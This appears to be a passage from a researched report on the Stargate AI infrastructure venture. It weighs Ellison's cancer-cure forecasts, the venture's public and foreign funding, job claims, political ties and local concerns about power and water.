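Evidence supports some worries about mRNA vaccines. The Covid-19 vaccines caused rare cases of heart inflammation, mostly in young men. How much such a risk matters depends on what the patient faces without the vaccine. Covid-19 posed little danger to a healthy man of 20, whereas in the melanoma trial, 30 per cent of patients on the standard drug alone had a recurrence or died within two years. A person could therefore reasonably refuse a Covid-19 vaccine but accept the melanoma vaccine.

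The American government has made a similar distinction. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, began winding down 22 federal mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. He argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways, such as Covid-19 and flu. That argument doesn't apply to cancer, and his department said that the decision didn't affect its other uses of mRNA. The cuts could still hurt cancer research if companies close factories or scientists leave the field.

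### Grants, forecasts and job cuts

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, gave $40 million to the UNC Lineberger Comprehensive Cancer Center in North Carolina to produce data that could make personal cancer vaccines more effective, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). The grant is the clearest connection between one of Stargate's partners and the kind of vaccine Ellison described, though it pays for data rather than computing.

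The same day, the foundation announced more than $125 million in grants for health datasets and explained its reasons in a post, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). Mahajan and Trefethen point out that AI has produced new results in parts of mathematics, where people can check an answer without collecting new observations. In biology, they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs to need both better models and more data. They add that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them.

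A model for designing the vaccine can only learn which mutations provoke an immune attack if laboratories have tested many of them in many patients. More data centres would help to train a larger model, but they wouldn't supply those test results.

At the White House, Ellison had set no date for the vaccine to reach patients. He made a much bolder claim on 27 October 2026 at Oracle's annual conference in Las Vegas, predicting that most types of cancer would disappear within five years, and certainly within ten, according to אור–אל (2026), in *החזון של אורקל*. He also said that the advances would reach the whole world, not only the rich, and described surgical robots that could remove a tumour's cells while sparing the healthy tissue around them.

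Ellison had a personal reason to care about cancer, because his mother died of it while he was at university. He called it one of the hardest experiences of his life. He also had a commercial interest. In the same keynote, he promoted Oracle's AI tools to hospitals that keep their records on software from its rival Epic, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Larry Ellison’s AI pitch to Epic hospitals*.

Ellison also argued that AI would improve clinical trials, a point that Nagraj (2026) highlighted in *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier*. Ellison said that trials mostly take place in large research hospitals in major cities, so their patients aren't varied enough. Oracle's software would let people join from anywhere, including from hospitals that use competing systems. This is sensible and could fill trials faster. But researchers have to wait for cancers to return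 before they can compare treatments, and faster enrollment wouldn't make that happen sooner. The melanoma trial would have shown no benefit in the first six months even with unlimited volunteers.

Five years is very short for developing cancer treatments. Intismeran's late-stage trial took about three years to produce first results, for one type of cancer, in patients who had already had surgery. Nearly 18 per cent of the vaccinated patients had a recurrence or died within two years. For most cancers to disappear by 2031, researchers would need far better treatments for many different diseases, and most of those treatments would have to be in trials already. Mahajan and Trefethen note that 90 per cent of drug candidates fail in trials. Ten years allows more time, but a vaccine that patients receive after surgery does not prevent the original tumour.

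Two weeks later, doctors rejected a similar forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had told investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that critics including Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that timeline impossible. "Impossible" may be too strong for a field that is changing so quickly, but the burden of proof is on the people setting the dates. *Cure for certain cancers is 'realistic' goal in next decade* (Stabile, 2026) reports a narrower forecast from one drug industry leader, who considers cures for certain cancers a realistic goal in that time. Doctors already cure some cancers, so predicting cures for a few more is a far smaller claim than Ellison's.

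Eight days after Ellison's prediction, the Ellison Medical Institute in Los Angeles, a cancer research centre that he funds, gave official notice that it would permanently lay off 88 employees in January 2027. Diniar (2026), in *Lembaga Riset Kanker Milik Larry Ellison PHK 88 Pegawai di Los Angeles*, cites the Los Angeles Times and adds that the institute gave no reason when asked. The institute grew out of Ellison's $200 million gift to the University of Southern California in 2016, and it combines a cancer clinic with laboratories that use AI. Its LinkedIn profile lists between 51 and 200 staff. If that is accurate, it is cutting at least 44 per cent of its jobs. Ellison also funds a separate research institute in Oxford, so he may be moving his money rather than withdrawing it.

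## In what sense was Stargate a national project?

Son, Ellison and Trump presented Stargate as a project for the whole country, but private companies planned, owned and ran it. The federal government put no money into it at the start. It has since become more involved, especially in Ohio, where it is leasing land to a SoftBank company and Japanese state lenders are backing a huge power plant as part of a trade deal.

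### Who made the national argument

According to the transcript of Trump's remarks, Ellison told the president, "We certainly couldn't do this without you," and added that it would "simply be impossible". He said AI held promise "for every American". Son called Stargate the beginning of a "golden age" of America, borrowing a phrase from Trump's speech the day before. "We wouldn't have decided unless you won," he said. He added that the partners had signed their agreement on inauguration day and that their four-year schedule for the $500 billion fell within Trump's term.

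Neither Son nor Ellison mentioned China or emergency powers. Trump mentioned both, and said the money companies were pledging to the United States would normally have gone abroad, "in particular, China". That is hard to believe of Stargate, because Crusoe was already building the first site in Texas and American export rules kept the most advanced AI chips out of China.

OpenAI, however, had been citing competition with China for months. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, its executives met Trump in a Las Vegas hotel in June 2024 and urged government investment in AI infrastructure, and fewer local rules and environmental reviews, so that America could beat China. *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*, by Kang and Metz, reports that Altman told Trump by telephone a few days before the inauguration that the industry would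 reach AGI during his presidency, and that the partners had a $100 billion deal to get there before Chinese competitors.

Son came closer to this argument in March 2026, when he said that a partnership with the government in Ohio "strengthens America's AI leadership", but he still didn't name China. His main case for superintelligence concerns all of humanity and gives no particular reason to prefer an American data centre to one in Japan.

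### Work that began before the election

Ellison himself undercut the word "impossible" a few sentences later by mentioning the construction in Texas, which had begun five months before the election. Kang and Metz report that the Stargate deal had also been in development for months, and that the partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit. In *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*, Nover quotes Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who called it "more about branding it with the White House imprimatur" than about any real role for Trump. OpenAI later made Trump's claim to credit even harder to defend. Seetharaman and Wang report that its executives had widened the Stargate label to include data centres launched months before the announcement.

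Son's claim is harder to refute because nobody can check what SoftBank would have decided if Trump had lost. But SoftBank had started buying OpenAI's shares in September 2024, before the election, so it already had a reason to want OpenAI's data centres built.

The best defence of Ellison is that the partners needed far more than the two buildings already begun, and that permits and electricity depend on governments. In autumn 2024 OpenAI told the Biden administration that planning and permitting such projects "can be lengthy and complex", especially for energy, according to Broadband Breakfast. On his first day in office, Trump signed an order to speed up energy permits. At the Stargate event he promised to use emergency declarations to let the companies generate power at their own sites.

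Biden had also offered help. A week before he left office, he ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites for gigawatt-scale data centres, according to Just Security. When a reporter asked Trump whether he would rescind that order, he said the order sounded like something he would like. He replaced it that July with his own, which also offered federal land. Trump may well have been more eager to help, but the partners would probably have had some federal support whoever won the election.

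### Who pays, owns and decides

In January 2025 the American government did not fund, own or direct Stargate. The four founders were to own the venture, and OpenAI would be the primary user of its data centres, as a person familiar with the deal told Defense One (2025). Jack Corrigan, a research analyst at Georgetown University, told Nover that even if other AI developers got access, OpenAI could use its control of operations to favour itself. That arrangement would be more typical of a company's own supplier than of a public utility.

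MGX, which is tied to Abu Dhabi, had the closest state ties of Stargate's founders. To Vima describes it as the fund of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. The partners had promised a "strategic capability" for America and its allies, so they could defend taking money from a friendly government. Still, some of the profits from an American national project would go to a foreign ruling family's fund.

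OpenAI has also taken the project abroad. In May 2025 it announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi with G42, a technology company that Sheikh Tahnoun controls. OpenAI was to get the first gigawatt of a planned 5 GW campus. The Journal reported that the deal was possible only because Trump's administration had decided to loosen Biden's limits on chip exports. Four months earlier Trump had said of AI, "We want it to be in this country". A campus in Abu Dhabi might still serve American interests by keeping an ally from buying Chinese technology, but it won't create many construction jobs in the United States.

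In October 2025 OpenAI asked for public money. Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 GW. He asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, among other things. He also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees to help American manufacturers produce more of the materials and equipment the industry needs, such as copper and transformers.

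The tax credit is worth up to 35 per cent of an investment, according to the Bloomberg Government opinion article *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*. If all of Stargate's $500 billion qualified, the Treasury would give up as much as $175 billion. Some of the spending surely wouldn't qualify, but even a fraction of that sum would make taxpayers major contributors.

The request became a political problem in November, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance data centres. Altman replied that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for them, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, still suggested in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling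 itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have to rescue it.

Warren wrote that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees that could prop up its data centres, although Lehane had asked for them on behalf of manufacturers. The tax credit, however, would have gone directly to data centres, and Altman's statement about guarantees didn't rule it out. State and local governments already provide less visible help. Data centres in states such as Texas and Ohio routinely get long property-tax breaks and cheap land, according to the Bloomberg Government article.

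### Federal land and Japanese money

SoftBank's planned 10 GW campus in Ohio comes closest to a national project in the full sense. The site, near Piketon, is a former federal plant that enriched uranium during the Cold War. The government is leasing the land to an affiliate of SoftBank's SB Energy, which has agreed to pay for a faster clean-up of the contaminated site, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet. SB Energy is also investing $4.2 billion in power lines with the local utility, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

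The campus is to get most of its electricity from new gas plants with a capacity of 9.2 GW, which account for $33.3 billion of Japanese funding. BusinessWorld (2026) reports that the plants were among the first investments under a trade deal in which Japan pledged $550 billion and Trump cut tariffs on Japanese goods to 15 per cent. According to Petroleum Australia, the money will come mainly as loans and guarantees from two Japanese state bodies, and the American president has to approve each project. The financial website Fintool reports that the two countries will share the profits equally until Japan recovers its investment, after which 90 per cent will go to the United States.

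In Ohio, the Japanese state is taking on much of the financial risk, so "private venture" no longer describes the arrangement very well. Son helped arrange this. Two people close to the negotiations said he had been "central" to progress between the Japanese and US governments, according to a Financial Times report carried in Spanish by El Cronista. He was helping set the terms of a public fund that would later finance a power plant for his own company's campus. Japan had its own reasons to agree, since its carmakers badly wanted lower tariffs, and El Cronista's sources don't suggest that Son did anything improper.

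The federal land may matter less than the officials' announcements imply. Forster (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that SB Energy's permit applications suggest it will build the first data centres on just over 1,000 acres of private land nearby. The federal government still promotes the project. Steffen (2026) reports in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* that Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, visited Cincinnati in October 2026 to praise what could be the world's largest data centre.

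### How many jobs?

Trump said Stargate would create more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". Only two buildings were under way in Abilene, so the venture couldn't have employed nearly that many people then. The construction workforce there later peaked at more than 6,400, according to the website gentic.news, or about 6 per cent of Trump's figure.

OpenAI forecasts more jobs for the Ohio campus, with 35,000 in construction over six years but only 2,500 long-term, Forster reports. That is 250 permanent jobs per gigawatt. At that rate, the partners would need 400 GW of data centres to employ 100,000 people permanently, forty times the 10 GW they originally planned.

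Trump's figure is therefore plausible only if it includes construction workers at many sites, and perhaps the factory workers who supply them. Such jobs can pay well, and six years is a long time for a construction job to last. But not every job at a site is a new one. Lehane estimated that OpenAI's plans would require about a fifth of the country's existing workforce in certain skilled trades, including specialised electricians. Unless the country trains many more of these workers, much of Stargate's workforce will come from other building projects.

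### The Manhattan Project comparison

Journalists soon compared Stargate with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as in BGR's *New $500 Billion Stargate Initiative Is Basically The Manhattan Project For AI*. Others mentioned the Apollo moon landings. Neither Son nor Ellison used BGR's phrase at the White House. Altman came nearest there when he called Stargate the most important project of the era.

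The comparison with the Manhattan Project works for size and urgency. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or just over $30 billion today. Stargate's goal is more than ten times as large, though it is a target rather than money already spent. Fear of a rival also drove both projects, with Germany in the first case and China in the second.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in most other ways. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret, for a single military purpose, and the government owned what it built. Stargate's founders announced their project on television and want to sell the results. Built In's *The Stargate Project* concludes that the focus appears to be commercial, despite Trump's visible involvement. Stargate also has competitors, whereas the government wanted only one atomic bomb programme. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher quoted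 in thezvi's *Stargate AI-1*, pointed out that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on data centres that year.

Belfield preferred to compare the whole wave of construction with the railways, the interstate highways or the telephone network. The railways seem the best match. Private companies built them for profit, often with federal land, and the railways changed the country even though many of their investors were ruined.

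### Ellison's gift and Oracle's gains

Supporters liked the promise of American leadership. BGR quoted Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, calling the timing "a huge signal for America leading in AI". Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, joined Altman in Abilene in September 2025, where Altman told guests, "We cannot fall behind". Altman had also invoked patriotism against Musk, telling him that Stargate was great for the country even if it was bad for Musk's companies, and that he hoped Musk would "mostly put America first".

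Critics worried about what the companies might get in return for their political support. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ellison had given about $45 million to a nonprofit that backed Trump's 2024 campaign. The law didn't require anyone to disclose the gift, so few people watching him at the White House could have known about it. Lake (2026), in *Larry Ellison quietly gave $45 million to a pro-Trump group*, discusses the gift alongside Oracle's later gains, including its part in the takeover of TikTok's American business. The Journal described Ellison's money as "key to the relationship", according to Political Wire (2026). Heer (2026), in *For Larry Ellison, Buying Trump Is the Bargain of the Century*, accuses Ellison of "shamelessly buying the government".

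The evidence doesn't support that accusation in the case of Stargate. OpenAI needed computing power, and Oracle was already part of the plans for Abilene before the election. The government didn't award Oracle its role. Ellison first supported Senator Tim Scott in that campaign, not Trump. Heer notes that the Ellison family and the White House deny any improper action. The White House told Lake that Trump works with every American business. TikTok is a more serious case because Trump personally signed the order that cleared the deal, but a gift followed by a favourable decision doesn't prove a bargain.

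Ellison's friendship with Trump probably also helped Stargate by giving Altman a way to reach the president. According to Kang and Metz, Altman was a longtime Democratic donor whom Musk was trying to keep out of Trump's circle, and he relied on Ellison and Son, among others, to gain access. To Vima adds that Ellison vouched for Altman. Such access is valuable even if nobody promises anything in return, and a rival AI company without such friends would have found it harder to announce its data centres from the White House.

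### Surveillance, national data and the neighbours

Two of Ellison's other talks made some people uneasy about his part in a national AI project. In September 2024, he told financial analysts about a future in which police body cameras would record constantly and AI would report any problems. He said the police would behave better and "citizens will be on their best behavior" too. In February 2025, three weeks after the Stargate announcement, he urged governments, in a conversation with former British prime minister Tony Blair at a summit in Dubai, to bring their national data together on one platform for AI to use, including health records and genetic data.

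Neither speech was about Stargate, and neither gives any reason to think that its data centres hold police footage or government records. But the Dubai proposal is relevant to the medicine Ellison promised at the White House. Researchers could learn a great deal about cancer from the linked records of a whole population. A government could also use those records to watch people, and the risk would depend largely on who was allowed to search them. Ellison also has a commercial interest in the proposal, because Oracle sells databases.

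People who live near the planned data centres tend to have more immediate worries. Forster reports growing opposition in Ohio and across the country, mostly over electricity bills and water. OpenAI has responded that SB Energy will pay for all the grid upgrades in Pike County, and that once the cooling system is full, the campus will use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. The two companies have also pledged $40 million each to local projects. Even if Son and Ellison are right that people everywhere will share in the cures and the superintelligence, some people will have to live near the power plants.
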